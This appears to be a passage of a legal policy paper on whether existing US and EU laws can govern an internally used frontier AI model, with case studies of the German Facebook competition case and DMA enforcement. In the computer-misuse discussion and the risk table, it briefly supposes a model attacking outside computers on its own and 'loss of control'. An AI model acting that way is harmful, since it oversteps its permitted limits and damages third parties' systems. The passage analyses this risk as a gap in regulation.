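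The developer in the example would have to handle Connecticut residents' data lawfully, advertise the finished model honestly and, from July, tell residents about the use of their data in training. None of the duties that Privacy World lists depends on how well the model can hack. The memorandum does not address criminal statutes, although EPIC's *Connecticut AG Issues Report on How Existing State Law Applies to AI* (2026) notes the memorandum's warning that they could still apply. Tong acknowledged the memorandum's limits, writing that it "focuses on the past and present, as it must".

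### The internal model under other laws

Data protection law is the first to apply to the example, because the GDPR applies before the model exists if the training data includes personal data. The developer needs a lawful reason to use that data. If its impact assessment shows a high risk that it can't reduce, it must consult the data protection authority before starting. The authority can also order the developer to hand over any information the authority needs for its work. But the GDPR protects the people whose data is used, so it might hardly apply to a model trained only on computer code, even though that model could be just as dangerous.

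Competition law would probably require nothing between January and July. A company can build a powerful model and keep it to itself without breaking the law, even if the model helps it improve its other products. A dominant developer might face a case later if it used the model to shut out rivals. The European Commission can investigate a whole sector before it suspects any particular company, but only to find out whether competition is working.

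The DMA would apply only if the developer were a gatekeeper, and then mainly to the services for which the Commission had designated it. A model that only employees use is not one of those services. The developer's use of training data might still breach the DMA, because a gatekeeper can't combine personal data from different services without users' consent, or use its business customers' private data to compete with them. The Commission can demand access to a company's algorithms and information about testing. On paper, this power would cover the hacking tests, but the Commission can use it only to enforce the DMA.

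Consumer law barely applies before July unless the developer misleads its existing customers, for example by advertising safety practices it doesn't follow. From July, the developer's claims about the new model must be true.

Product liability applies once someone has been harmed. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the company was careless. A developer has a defence if it had not yet supplied the product to anyone, so a victim of an accident during internal use would probably have to prove negligence, which is harder because the company holds the evidence.

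Computer misuse law makes it a crime to break into someone else's computer, so an employee who used a frontier model to do so would commit an ordinary offence. Training the model would normally be legal, because EU rules on hacking tools cover only programs made mainly for crime, and only when the maker intends that use. If the model attacked an outside computer on its own, prosecutors would struggle to find a person with the intent that hacking offences usually require.

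Export control law would require nothing of the developer's American staff. The general rules on dangerous end uses focus on missiles, some drones, military uses, and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so they are hard to apply to criminal hacking. In practice, the Commerce Department would need to learn about the model and send a letter.

| Law | Who could demand information | When in the example |
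| --- | --- | --- |
| Data protection | Data protection authorities | From the start of training, if it uses personal data |
| Competition | European Commission, national authorities | Once they have a concern about competition |
| DMA | European Commission | At any time, but only to enforce the DMA |
| Consumer protection | FTC, state attorneys general | From January in an FTC industry study; otherwise once they suspect a violation |
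| Product liability | A court, for an injured person | After harm and a claim |
| Computer misuse | Police and prosecutors | Once they suspect a crime |
| Export control | US Commerce Department | When the developer needs a licence |

### Which risks the laws cover

The next table combines the American and European laws and leaves out statutes written for AI, some of which address the risks in the table's lower half. "Covered" means that an authority has clear power to act against the harm, even if it is slow to do so.

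| Risk | Main existing laws | Coverage | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal data misuse | GDPR, state privacy laws | Covered | Data is hard to remove from a trained model |
| Exclusion of rivals | Competition law, DMA | Covered | Cases can take years |
| Deception | Consumer law | Covered | Needs a misleading claim or omission |
| Discrimination | Civil rights law | Covered | Victims may not know that AI was involved |
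| Dangerous capability | Export control, product liability | Partly covered | No safety standard to meet before release |
| Loss of control | Computer misuse law, negligence | Partly covered | Mostly acts after harm; hacking offences need intent |
| Internal use by foreign staff | US export control | Partly covered | Depends on a letter about a particular model |
| Internal use by other staff | None that sets precautions | Gap | Authorities can ask questions but not require safeguards |

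For the last row, a president could try to use Title I of the Defense Production Act to order the developer to stop using the model and work on something else. Whether to count that as coverage is a matter of judgment, since it would rely on an unprecedented use of a power that may soon expire.

The pattern fits Shavell's theory. The risks marked as covered usually have an identifiable victim and a company that can pay or change its conduct. Coverage is weaker for precautions that a developer should take before anyone is hurt. The table does not measure how well authorities use their powers, so it is stronger evidence that a gap exists than that a covered risk is under control.

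### Missing duties, information and expertise

Even where an authority has some power, the developer may have no duty to take precautions. In the example, none of these laws requires the developer to test the model for hacking ability before employees use it, or to keep the model off the internet. The developer must secure personal data, but a thief might steal the model's weights without taking any personal data. Coordination can't fix this, because none of the authorities has the power to require these precautions.

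The government can sometimes get the same result through pressure. An article in Lawfare found it unclear what law would let the president require safety reviews before release, but developers can volunteer models for testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questions how voluntary such a review is now that Commerce has put export controls on Anthropic's models. A power can therefore change what companies do even when officials rarely use it, which partly answers the main objection to legal mapping. However, pressure is a poor substitute for a duty because other developers can't tell what standard they must meet. According to Just Security, the government published neither its order to Anthropic nor its reasons.

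Missing information is a different problem, and existing law could solve more of it. The FTC could order an industry study, and Commerce could again use section 705 for as long as Congress keeps it in force. But an agency needs a reason to ask, and in the example no law would have ensured that any safety authority learned of the model before July. Hadfield's proposed registry would help if developers had to register models before using them internally. In August 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) said voluntary company reports were insufficient and called for compulsory incident reporting, with a power to investigate, and more visibility into internal use.

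An authority may also have the power and the information but lack the expertise to judge the danger. A data protection authority, for example, could receive the developer's risk assessment but have no staff who understand cyberattacks. Similarly, Bullock and colleagues think the US health department might manage to oversee AI for drug discovery but is poorly placed to oversee frontier models in general.

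Coordination is most useful here. S&P Global reported that when members of Congress asked the head of Commerce's export control bureau whether the bureau had analysed Anthropic's models itself, the official said that was CAISI's job. The bureau could restrict a model but relied on another part of the department to judge the risk. Agencies that want their own experts can use section 703 of the Defense Production Act to hire outside the normal civil service rules and pay higher salaries, but that section needs regular renewal.

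## The German Facebook case

In 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's federal competition authority, decided that Facebook had abused its market power by breaking data protection law. No court had yet accepted this reading of the law, and the authority went on to defend it for more than five years. According to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2023), no competition authority had found an abuse on that basis before.

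### What the authority prohibited

Anyone who signed up to Facebook had to accept terms that let its owner, now called Meta, collect data about them outside the social network. This data came from Meta's other services, such as Instagram and WhatsApp, and from other companies' websites and apps that used Meta's tools, including the Like and Share buttons. Meta linked the data to each person's Facebook account and used the resulting profile to target advertising. *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a commentary on the case, lists Tinder, healthcare websites and the sites of political parties among the websites and apps that used these tools. A profile could therefore contain clues about someone's health, sexuality or politics even if they had never mentioned them on Facebook.

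A competition authority was not the obvious body to deal with this. When the European Commission reviewed Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in October 2014, it said that privacy concerns about the concentration of data fell under data protection law (Parona, 2024, *Addressing the Interplay Between Competition Law and Data Protection Law*). The Bundeskartellamt opened its case on 2 March 2016, the month before the EU adopted the GDPR.

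On 6 February 2019, the Bundeskartellamt prohibited Meta from combining data from outside Facebook with the accounts of private users in Germany without their consent. Consent would not count if people had to give it to use Facebook. Heinz (2019) notes in *Bundeskartellamt hits „don't like"-button on Facebook* that the company had 12 months to stop the practice and had to propose its own solutions.

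### From a GDPR breach to an abuse of dominance

The authority first had to show that Meta was dominant. It defined the market as social networks for private use in Germany, which left out professional networks such as LinkedIn, and found that Facebook had more than 95% of the daily users. Facebook objected that over 40% of German social media users did not use it, and that it competed directly with YouTube, Snapchat and Twitter. Both figures can be right, because they describe different groups of users. The finding of dominance depended heavily on which services the authority counted as rivals.

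The authority then had to show that Meta had broken the GDPR. A company needs a legal ground to process personal data, and the Bundeskartellamt rejected every ground Meta offered. Users had not consented freely, since they could refuse only by giving up Facebook and had no comparable network to join. Meta did not need the outside data to fulfil its contract with users, because a social network can work without knowing which other websites its members visit. The company's commercial interests also did not outweigh its users' privacy.

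A dominant company can break the GDPR without abusing its market power, for example by losing its staff records. The Bundeskartellamt connected Meta's GDPR breach to its market power in part through an existing principle of German competition law. As Parona explains, authorities may judge a dominant company's terms by legal principles that protect the weaker side in an unequal negotiation. The Bundeskartellamt treated the GDPR as a source of such principles. It also argued that the unlawfully collected data gave Meta an advantage over rivals that obeyed the law. The data made Meta's advertising more precise and made it harder for anyone to launch a competing network.

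### Why the German courts disagreed

Meta appealed on 11 February 2019. On 26 August, well before the 12 months were up, the Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court suspended the order until it could decide the appeal. Etteldorf (2019) reports in *OLG Düsseldorf expresses serious doubt over legality of Bundeskartellamt's Facebook decision* that the judges considered the order potentially unlawful.

The Düsseldorf judges' main objection concerned cause and effect. If a small social network used the same terms as Facebook and people still joined, that would suggest that a company did not need market power to impose them, so Facebook's use of them would not be an abuse of its power. The judges pointed out that other companies did use similar terms and that nobody had to join Facebook. On this view, a GDPR breach was irrelevant, and they did not examine it closely.

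Mondaq's *Düsseldorf Court's Decision Suspending the Bundeskartellamt's Facebook Ruling* explains that the Bundeskartellamt had a much looser idea of causation. It thought it was enough that a dominant company had broken a rule meant to protect the weaker party. It did not try to prove that Meta could impose the terms only because it was dominant.

The Düsseldorf judges also found the order unsuitable for protecting Meta's rivals, according to the translated excerpts in CRonline Blog's *Düsseldorf Court of Appeal Revokes Antitrust Authority's Data Processing Prohibition for Facebook*. The order allowed Meta to combine data with users' consent, but they reasoned that if the combined data shut out rivals, it did so whether or not users had agreed.

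On 23 June 2020, the Federal Court of Justice ended the suspension, but its reasoning differed from the Bundeskartellamt's. It asked what users could have expected in a competitive market. In a survey for the case, a significant number of users had said they would rather not hand over data from outside Facebook. If networks had to compete for these users, at least one would have reason to offer a less personalised service that collected less data. Facebook offered only the more personalised service, so these users had to give up data for personalisation they did not want.

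The Federal Court of Justice also answered the example of the small network, reasoning that smaller companies may copy a dominant company's terms, so similar terms elsewhere don't show what competition would produce. The judges accepted a looser causal link than the Düsseldorf court had required because the same conduct harmed users and strengthened Meta against its rivals in advertising. In weighing the interests, they gave particular importance to the German constitutional right to control information about oneself. They also considered the GDPR but did not decide whether users had validly consented.

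The two courts disagreed mainly about competition law, so a lawyer could side with either one whether or not they thought Meta had broken the GDPR.

### The cooperation procedure

The appeal itself was still before the Düsseldorf court, which paused the case on 24 March 2021 and referred a series of questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The main question was whether a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR, given that EU law entrusts enforcement of the GDPR to data protection authorities. Ireland's authority had the lead role for Meta, whose main EU company is Irish.

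On 4 July 2023, in Case C-252/21, the CJEU ruled that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR when examining whether a dominant company has abused its position. *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2023) describes compliance or non-compliance with the GDPR as a possible "vital clue" to whether the company is competing by normal methods. Ignoring data protection law would disregard the importance of personal data in digital markets. But the authority may make such a finding only where it needs one to establish an abuse, and it does not take over the data protection authority's role.

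No EU legislation said how the two kinds of authority should cooperate, so the judges derived a procedure from the duty of sincere cooperation, the EU treaty duty on authorities to assist and respect one another. The ruling, which the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights reproduces in FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), sets out what a competition authority must do when it examines a company's data terms:

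1. It checks whether a data protection authority has already decided on the same terms or similar ones.
2. If so, it can't depart from that decision, but it can still draw its own conclusions under competition law.
3. It consults the data protection authority if it is unsure what an earlier decision covers, or if that authority is examining the terms at the same time. It must also consult if nobody has examined the terms and it believes they break the GDPR. The consultation should resolve any doubts and settle whether to wait for the other authority's decision.
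4. It may continue if the data protection authority raises no objection or fails to answer within a reasonable time.

The data protection authority, in turn, must respond within a reasonable time and should say if it intends to open its own investigation.

The Bundeskartellamt had met these requirements before they were written down. It had contacted Germany's federal data protection authority, Hamburg's regional authority and the Irish authority. They confirmed that they were not investigating similar facts, and none objected.

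If the Irish authority had already found that Meta's terms complied with the GDPR, the Bundeskartellamt could not have built its case on a GDPR breach. It might still have used the Federal Court of Justice's argument that users would have had more choice in a competitive market, since terms can comply with the GDPR and still be an abuse of dominance. The procedure prevents two authorities from contradicting each other on the GDPR but lets them reach different results under different laws.

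### What the ruling leaves open

The procedure is least clear when the authorities disagree, because the ruling does not specify what happens if the data protection authority objects. *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* infers that the competition authority must then drop the GDPR argument, though it may pursue an abuse on other grounds. This would give the data protection authority a near-veto over the GDPR argument. Parona is less certain, and says the judges left questions unanswered, including whether the data protection authority's opinion is binding.

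Parona also asks what triggers the duty to consult, what form the consultation should take, and whether one authority could take over a case from another. The ruling sets no deadline for a reply, and a six-month wait that might seem reasonable in a case that lasted more than eight years could be too long for frontier AI. If the length of task that leading AI models can complete keeps doubling about every 3.6 months, the rate Kinniment and colleagues reported in 2026, it would more than triple in six months.

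Authorities could also contradict each other later. In Parona's example, a competition authority concludes in passing that a company's data practices comply with the GDPR. The company continues them, believing they are lawful, until a data protection authority finds a breach. Early consultation makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Parona wants legislators to write the procedure into law, arguing that authorities cooperate better when statutes set the requirements and deadlines.

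Van Bael & Bellis doubted that the duty of sincere cooperation would be particularly effective. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Getting Clued into the Interplay between Data Protection Regulation and Competition Law* (2023) found that the ruling avoided the main dispute over how far a competition authority may go in applying the GDPR. Brook and Eben (2023), in *Another Missed Opportunity*, criticised the ruling for not clarifying how EU competition law relates to national laws.

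These criticisms are fair, but some set a high standard for a court, which rules on the questions put to it. The three data protection authorities had raised no objection, so the judges did not have to resolve a conflict between regulators. The case is therefore better evidence that authorities can avoid a conflict than that they can settle one.

### How the case ended and how long it took

Neither German court gave a final ruling on whether the 2019 order was lawful. While the appeal was pending, Meta and the Bundeskartellamt negotiated over how to carry out the order, and on 10 October 2024 the authority announced it was closing the case. Meta withdrew its appeal, which made the order final.

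By then, Meta had made or promised several changes. An Accounts Centre let people decide whether to link Facebook with Instagram and other Meta services. Cookie settings let them keep data from other companies' websites separate. People who did so could still use their Facebook account to log in elsewhere, which had previously required accepting the combination of all their data. Users who had already agreed to the combination would see prominent notices linking to the new choices. Meta would still combine some data for security purposes, whatever a user chose, but only for a limited period.

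| What the clock measures | Date reached | Time since 2 March 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First decision | 6 February 2019 | 2 years 11 months |
| Changed conduct | June 2023, using the announcement of the Accounts Centre | 7 years 3 months |
| Final outcome | 10 October 2024, without a final judgment | 8 years 7 months |

It is debatable when Meta changed its conduct. In January 2020, it introduced a tool that let users see and disconnect data about their activity on other websites and apps. Counting from that date would cut the time to 3 years 11 months. But the tool required users to undo the combination of their data themselves, whereas the order required Meta to get their consent first. The Bundeskartellamt's *Proceedings against Meta/Facebook* describes the Accounts Centre, introduced during 2023, as the first tool to give users a largely free and informed choice. Even 2023 may be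 too early, because some of the other measures were still a few weeks away in October 2024.

The Bundeskartellamt reached its first decision in less than half the time the Commission had needed in Google Shopping. Yet conduct took slightly longer to change, at 7 years 3 months compared with 6 years 10 months. The court-ordered suspension explains only ten months of the delay. Another three years passed between the end of the suspension and the announcement of the Accounts Centre, while the company and the authority discussed its design. Theory predicts such a delay when a company can dispute what compliance requires, although here it arose under a general ban on abuse rather than a specific ex ante duty.

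The reference to the CJEU took 2 years 3 months and settled a question of principle for competition authorities throughout the EU, so the next authority to rely on the GDPR should not have to repeat that step. It will still have to prove dominance, consult other regulators and defend its remedy in court.

### Two market failures

Economists would see two separate market failures in the case. One is market power, because Facebook's users could not take their friends with them to another network, so Meta could impose terms they might have refused elsewhere. The other is that people often do not understand what a company will do with their data, and a cleverly designed screen can steer even a careful person into agreeing.

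Each failure makes the other worse. People who have only one network to choose from gain little by reading its privacy policy, because they have no other policy to compare it with. When policies are hard to understand, a rival that collects less data struggles to convince people that it is better. Meta can then gather more data, sell more precise advertising and become harder to challenge.

Correcting one failure while leaving the other in place may achieve little, and can even do harm. Economists describe this problem with the theory of second best. A monopoly that runs a polluting factory keeps its prices high, so it produces less than competing companies would. Breaking up the monopoly would lower prices, but without a pollution rule it would also increase pollution. Similarly, a new social network might offer people more choice without making them better at judging what each network does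 with their data.

Data protection law deals mainly with the second failure. It sets the same minimum standards for all companies, while competition might have given users something better than the minimum. A data protection authority also lacks the tools to restore competition. In 2023, the CJEU ruled that users can validly consent to a dominant company's use of their data, but that dominance is an important factor in deciding whether they consented freely, which the company must prove. The ruling helps a little by letting a data protection authority take market power into account, but it doesn't give users another network to join.

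Competition law deals with market power, but the German remedy relied on users to make good choices. Suppose 30 of every 100 users would refuse the combination if they understood it, but a confusing screen leads 25 of those 30 to accept. Meta could then combine data on 95 of every 100 users. With a clear screen it could still combine data on 70, which might be enough to stay ahead of its rivals in advertising. The Düsseldorf court had made a similar point about rivals when it suspended the order. A ban on combining the data, with or without consent, would have protected rivals better, but it would have taken the choice away from users who wanted a more personalised service.

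This analysis supports the Bundeskartellamt's decision to act, but only part of its reasoning. A GDPR breach by a dominant company is not always an abuse, and a company can exploit its users while meeting the GDPR's minimum standards. A breach is therefore better treated as one factor among several, which is close to what the CJEU later did. There was also a practical argument for acting, because data protection authorities had done little to enforce the GDPR against the largest platforms. A competition authority that can act more effectively does not need to wait for them.

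In *Facebook proceeding concluded* (2024), the Bundeskartellamt explained that it had closed the case at its discretion and that some competition concerns might remain. It left data protection authorities to check whether consent was truly free, and noted that consumer law could apply to the design of Meta's screens. The Commission could act under the DMA, which contains a duty modelled on the German case. It was not yet clear whether those authorities would take up the remaining problems.

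### What carries over to frontier AI

Existing law proved more flexible in this case than its critics expected. It may not have filled a gap, however, because a data protection authority could already act against unlawful consent. The exploitation of users by a company they could not easily leave was harder to address, but the Bundeskartellamt did so without a new statute. It also pursued conduct that three data protection authorities were not investigating, which is the benefit Freeman and Rossi would expect from overlapping powers.

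That benefit depends on the company being dominant. Suppose a new AI developer with few customers trains a model on personal data without a legal basis. A data protection authority could act, but the Bundeskartellamt could not use the reasoning from the Facebook case, however serious the breach.

Dominance would be hard to establish even for a leading developer. Meta disputed that it was dominant, although the authority put its share of daily users above 95%. In frontier AI, several companies sell competing models, and a new release can quickly change which one is ahead. An authority might spend years proving that a developer had market power, and a rival might overtake that developer before the decision.

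The CJEU's reasoning could extend beyond privacy. The judgment gives data protection as an example of "rules other than those relating to competition law". *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* suggests that breaking environmental law could also count as a sign of abuse where it distorts competition. By the same logic, a dominant AI developer might be abusing its position if it skipped legally required safety tests and so released its models sooner than rivals that obeyed the law.

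But another law would first have to require those tests. The Bundeskartellamt could use the GDPR because it already told companies when they may process personal data. In the earlier example of the hacking model, no general law set such a rule, so a competition authority would have no breach to point to. It could instead rely on constitutional rights, as the Federal Court of Justice did, but it would still have to show that the developer had abused a dominant position.

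One case is also weak evidence of how often authorities will cooperate this well. The Bundeskartellamt was willing to pursue an untested argument for years, and the data protection authorities were content to let it proceed. Cases that authorities considered but never opened leave no comparable record, so the Facebook case may make coordination look more reliable than it usually is.

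## The enforcement record of the Digital Markets Act

The German Facebook order bound one company in one country, and the case lasted more than eight years. Before it closed, the EU turned much the same remedy into a general duty. Article 5(2) of the DMA forbids gatekeepers to combine personal data from a designated service with data from their other services, or from other companies' services, unless the user consents. The Commission can enforce this rule without proving that the company dominates a market or broke the GDPR.

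Gatekeepers must also offer a less personalised but equivalent service to users who refuse consent. Germany's Federal Court of Justice relied on a survey to argue that some Facebook users would want such a service. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which supports the first official review of the DMA, now provides evidence of users' actual choices. More than 45% withhold consent from some gatekeepers, and up to 90% refuse in some situations. The Commission doesn't name the companies, and it warns that the design of a consent screen can strongly affect what users choose.

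### How the law works

The DMA lists the types of service it covers, including search engines, app stores, social networks, operating systems, browsers, cloud computing and virtual assistants. Enforcement can involve up to five steps:

1. A company checks its own figures and notifies the Commission if it meets the thresholds. It needs an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. The service needs at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, also in each of the last three years.
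2. The Commission designates the company as a gatekeeper for that service, unless the company shows that businesses don't depend on the service to reach their customers. After a market investigation, the Commission can also designate a service that misses the thresholds.
3. The gatekeeper has six months to comply with the duties in Articles 5 to 7, such as letting users remove pre-installed apps. It must publish a summary of its compliance report every year.
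4. Officials discuss the company's measures with it and with other businesses, a process they call regulatory dialogue. If a duty in Article 6 or 7 needs more detail, the Commission can open a specification proceeding and has six months to set out what the company must do.
5. If the company still falls short, the Commission can open a non-compliance proceeding, which it aims to finish within 12 months. It can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and add daily penalties if the breach continues.

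The thresholds can catch services that matter little, so companies have a right to object. By April 2026, the Commission had received 15 objections. It accepted seven outright, rejected three and examined five in market investigations. Apple's advertising and maps services met the thresholds in November 2025, but the Commission decided ten weeks later not to designate them.

Removal from the list can take longer. In March 2024, Meta asked the Commission to remove Facebook Marketplace because the company had taken business sellers off the service. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) dates the removal to April 2025, more than 13 months after the request.

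### Case by case

The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925*, published in April 2026, lists seven gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Together they provided 23 designated services. The Commission had opened seven non-compliance and four specification proceedings. The Commission's staff working document lists six non-compliance cases because it omits one that began in November 2025.

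Three months after the review, the Commission fined Google in two of the open cases. Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) reports fines of €460 million for favouring its own services in search and €430 million for restricting app developers.

| Proceeding | Opened | Outcome | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple, offers outside the App Store | 25 March 2024 | €500 million fine, 23 April 2025 | 13 months |
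| Meta, consent to combining data | 25 March 2024 | €200 million fine, 23 April 2025 | 13 months |
| Apple, choice of browser and default apps | 25 March 2024 | Closed after Apple made changes, 23 April 2025 | 13 months |
| Google, search rankings | 25 March 2024 | €460 million fine, 23 July 2026 | 28 months |
| Google, offers outside Google Play | 25 March 2024 | €430 million fine, 23 July 2026 | 28 months |
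| Apple, alternative app stores | 24 June 2024 | Still open at the April 2026 review | 22 months by then |
| Google, ranking of news publishers' pages | 13 November 2025 | Still open at the April 2026 review | 5 months by then |
| Apple, two specification proceedings | September 2024 | Decisions on 19 March 2025 | 6 months |
| Google, two specification proceedings | 27 January 2026 | Still open at the April 2026 review | 3 months by then |

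Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes first Digital Markets Act review* says the review found that investigations take around twice as long as the 12-month target. Neither the review nor the staff working document contains that finding, and the dates only partly support it. The first three cases to finish were a month late, but when the review appeared, Google's two older cases had lasted 25 months and Apple's app store case 22. The five finished cases took 19 months on average.

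Google's search case slowed down after the preliminary findings. The Commission took 12 months to issue them and another 16 to reach a decision. In Apple's case about outside offers, it took only three months to issue preliminary findings and another ten to reach a decision.

Part of the difference may be due to conflicting demands from the businesses that depend on Google Search. Comparison sites wanted more space in the results, while hotels and airlines feared losing visibility to them. In April 2026, the Commission was still discussing with Google a design that would take account of both groups.

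Politics may also have slowed enforcement. Kirkwood (2026), in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*, reports rumours that DMA cases had stalled and that tech rules were part of trade talks with the United States. Aline Blankertz of Rebalance Now criticised the review for omitting American pressure. Rumours are weak evidence, and the Commission did eventually fine Google. But no other regulator can take a decision under the DMA if the Commission hesitates.

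National courts provide a partial backup. A German email provider, 1&1 Mail & Media, sued Google for requiring people to use Gmail when they set up an Android phone, and in August 2025 a court in Mainz ordered Google to stop. By the time of the review, the Commission knew of close to ten national lawsuits that relied on the DMA. A frontier AI law with a single enforcer would have the same weakness, and lawsuits would be a weaker backup because few people could sue over a danger that had not yet harmed them.

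The two specification proceedings against Apple show the value of a firm deadline. Both finished within the six months the law allows, although they were easier than non-compliance cases because the Commission didn't have to prove a breach or justify a fine. Several respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted binding deadlines for non-compliance cases too, but the Commission saw no reason to change the rules.

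A quick decision was followed by a slower change in conduct. One of the two decisions requires Apple to open nine iPhone features to other companies' devices, such as smartwatches and headphones. Apple had opened four by December 2025, nine months after the decision, and the other five were due during 2026. Apple also appealed both decisions. Theory predicted this pattern for specific duties.

### Whether competition law would have taken longer

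The Commission claims in its review that competition law would have needed "a significantly longer timeframe" to achieve the same results, if it could have achieved them at all. It supports this claim with the 2020 impact assessment it wrote to justify proposing the DMA. The Commission is therefore judging its own law against a hypothetical alternative.

The Commission has pursued Google under both EU competition law and the DMA for favouring its own services in search results, which allows a more direct comparison of the two laws. The DMA case covers hotel, transport and sports results as well as shopping.

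| What the clock measures | Google Shopping, competition law | Google Search, DMA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First decision | 6 years 7 months | 2 years 4 months |
| Changed conduct, using the deadline in the order | 6 years 10 months | 2 years 6 months |
| Final judgment | 13 years 10 months | None yet |

The DMA looks more than four years faster, but some of that advantage may come from experience. By 2024, the Commission had spent years studying Google's results pages and defending its first decision in court. A second competition case might also have been quicker than the first. The Commission's case about Google's Android contracts took a little over three years to reach a first decision, from April 2015 to July 2018. Compared with that case, the DMA's advantage is less than a year.

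The time needed to pass the law also matters. The Commission proposed the DMA in December 2020, and the first duties applied in March 2024. The fine for Google's search results came 5 years 7 months after the proposal, only a year less than the fine in Google Shopping took. Legislators spend that time only once, whereas each competition case requires a new analysis of the market and the company's power in it. For frontier AI, though, the first few years could matter most.

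Decision dates also understate what the DMA achieved, because some companies changed their conduct before the Commission opened a case or while it was still investigating. Google removed some links to its own maps, shopping and flight services to comply with the DMA. Although the Commission later found Google's measures inadequate, Google had acted before any decision, whereas in the Google Shopping antitrust case it made changes only after it was fined. Apple improved its browser choice screen during an investigation that ended without a fine.

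Competition law can also move faster than its reputation suggests. In December 2025, the Commission opened a competition case into Meta's policy of keeping other companies' AI assistants off WhatsApp. By 9 February 2026, it had told Meta it might impose interim measures. The Commission used competition law because it could apply a general ban to conduct the DMA's drafters had not foreseen.

The Commission is probably right that the DMA reaches a first decision sooner and changes some conduct without a decision. The phrase "significantly longer" is harder to defend if the comparison is with the Android case instead of Google Shopping. There is also too little evidence to compare how long final judgments take. Google lost its last appeal in the Android case on 2 July 2026, more than 11 years after the case began. Under the DMA, appeals by Apple, Meta and ByteDance were still pending when the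 Commission published its annual report in May 2026. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had already lost one challenge to its designation in July 2024.

The DMA has not produced larger fines than EU antitrust law. Google's fine for its search results was less than a fifth of the €2.42 billion fine in Google Shopping, though the DMA breach was also much shorter. Many respondents to the consultation wanted higher fines, while gatekeepers wanted the Commission to base fines only on EU revenue. The Commission considers its powers strong enough. Google's combined fines came to less than half a percent of Alphabet's yearly turnover, far below the 10% limit, so the Commission could impose much larger fines without a new law.

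### Formal compliance and its costs

The DMA has visibly changed some products. iPhone owners in the EU can install apps from alternative stores, and two small messaging services can exchange messages with WhatsApp. The browser company Aloha reported a 250% increase in new users after phones began to show a choice of browsers. Firefox's daily users on iPhones doubled in Germany and France. These figures come from companies that benefit from the law, and a large percentage increase can represent few people when a browser started with few users.

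Other changes have had little practical effect. Apple and Google no longer require developers to use their payment systems, but several developers say that other terms still make alternatives impractical. Google offers rival search engines a licence to its search data, as the DMA requires, but uptake has been negligible. Potential customers want broader data, better terms and anonymisation that leaves the data useful.

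Companies' responses to requests for access to their operating systems give a rough measure of practical compliance. Apple received 102 requests between May and December 2025 and reported releasing solutions in response to 22. Google had received 57 public requests by March 2026 but had not released a solution in response to any of them. Some requests may have been unreasonable or not covered by the law, so these numbers don't prove a breach, but they do show that a company can have a procedure for granting access and still grant little.

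Small design choices can have a large effect too. Epic Games, which runs an alternative app store, reported that 65% of people who tried to install it on an iPhone gave up before finishing. Apple changed the process in July 2025, while the Commission was investigating, and the share fell to 25%, even though the right to install another store hadn't changed. An AI safety law could have a similar problem if it required developers to run tests but nobody checked whether the tests were any good.

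Critics say that gatekeepers' compliance reports don't help enough with such checks. Several respondents called the reports self-serving and said nobody independent had verified them, and others objected to how much companies removed from the public versions. They suggested independent audits and published tests. The Commission plans to ask for more specific measures of compliance while cutting unnecessary reporting, which may be difficult to combine.

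Gatekeepers argue that some duties are too broad, weaken privacy or security, and discourage new products. In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back several features in the EU, including one that lets people control an iPhone from a Mac, because of the DMA's rules on access for competitors. The Commission replies that legislators took such drawbacks into account and that the drawbacks should shrink as companies start to plan for compliance when they design products. The DMA also lets gatekeepers take strictly necessary and proportionate security measures when they open phones to other app stores.

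Gatekeepers complain that their duties are unclear, but by April 2026 none had asked for a specification proceeding, which any gatekeeper can request to clarify its duties. Their complaints would be more convincing if they had. A company has little reason to ask if it expects the Commission to demand more than the company already offers.

Delayed features are harder to judge. They harm European users if the product is useful and safe, and they may put political pressure on the Commission to relax the rules. In frontier AI, however, delaying a release could be the purpose of a safety rule. The number of delayed releases would therefore be weak evidence of whether an AI law had failed unless one also knew how dangerous the products were.

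Smaller businesses can also lose out. Trade associations reported that Google's changes to its results pages cut direct sales or web traffic by 20–30% for small hotels and restaurants, and unpaid search traffic by 40–50% for some retailers. The DMA imposes no compliance costs on small businesses, as the Commission points out, but a hotel can still lose customers because of how a gatekeeper chooses to comply. The Commission has not endorsed Google's design, and a different one might have done less damage.

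### Who answered the consultation

People and organisations volunteered much of the evidence about these effects. The Commission received 290 contributions to its main consultation in 2025, 97 replies to a separate questionnaire on AI, and 62 responses to a general call for evidence. Most of the feedback was qualitative.

About 27% of respondents to the main consultation declared a link to a gatekeeper, as did 35% of those who answered the AI questionnaire. These links don't reliably show whether a respondent sided with gatekeepers, because they include both funding from a gatekeeper and ordinary contracts, such as selling an app through Apple's store. A developer in a dispute with Apple could therefore count as having a link to it.

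The replies can be biased in both directions, because gatekeepers have an obvious reason to criticise the law and their rivals gain from stricter enforcement. Trade associations were the largest group in the main consultation, with 83 contributions, while end users made 38. People who found a new browser they liked through a choice screen probably never heard of the consultation. The replies are useful for finding problems, but they can't show how common those problems are or whether most Europeans are better off.

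### Cloud and AI services

The DMA's specific list of services makes many cases simpler, but it also makes the law slower to respond when the market changes. Even a listed service may not be subject to the DMA's obligations. Cloud services, which run software and store data for other businesses, including many AI developers, have been on the list from the start. But in 2023 the major providers told the Commission that they didn't meet the thresholds.

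The Act's thresholds suit consumer services better than cloud services. Kirkwood explains that institutions often buy cloud services, so a very large provider can appear to have few users. Three American companies hold more than 65% of the EU cloud market.

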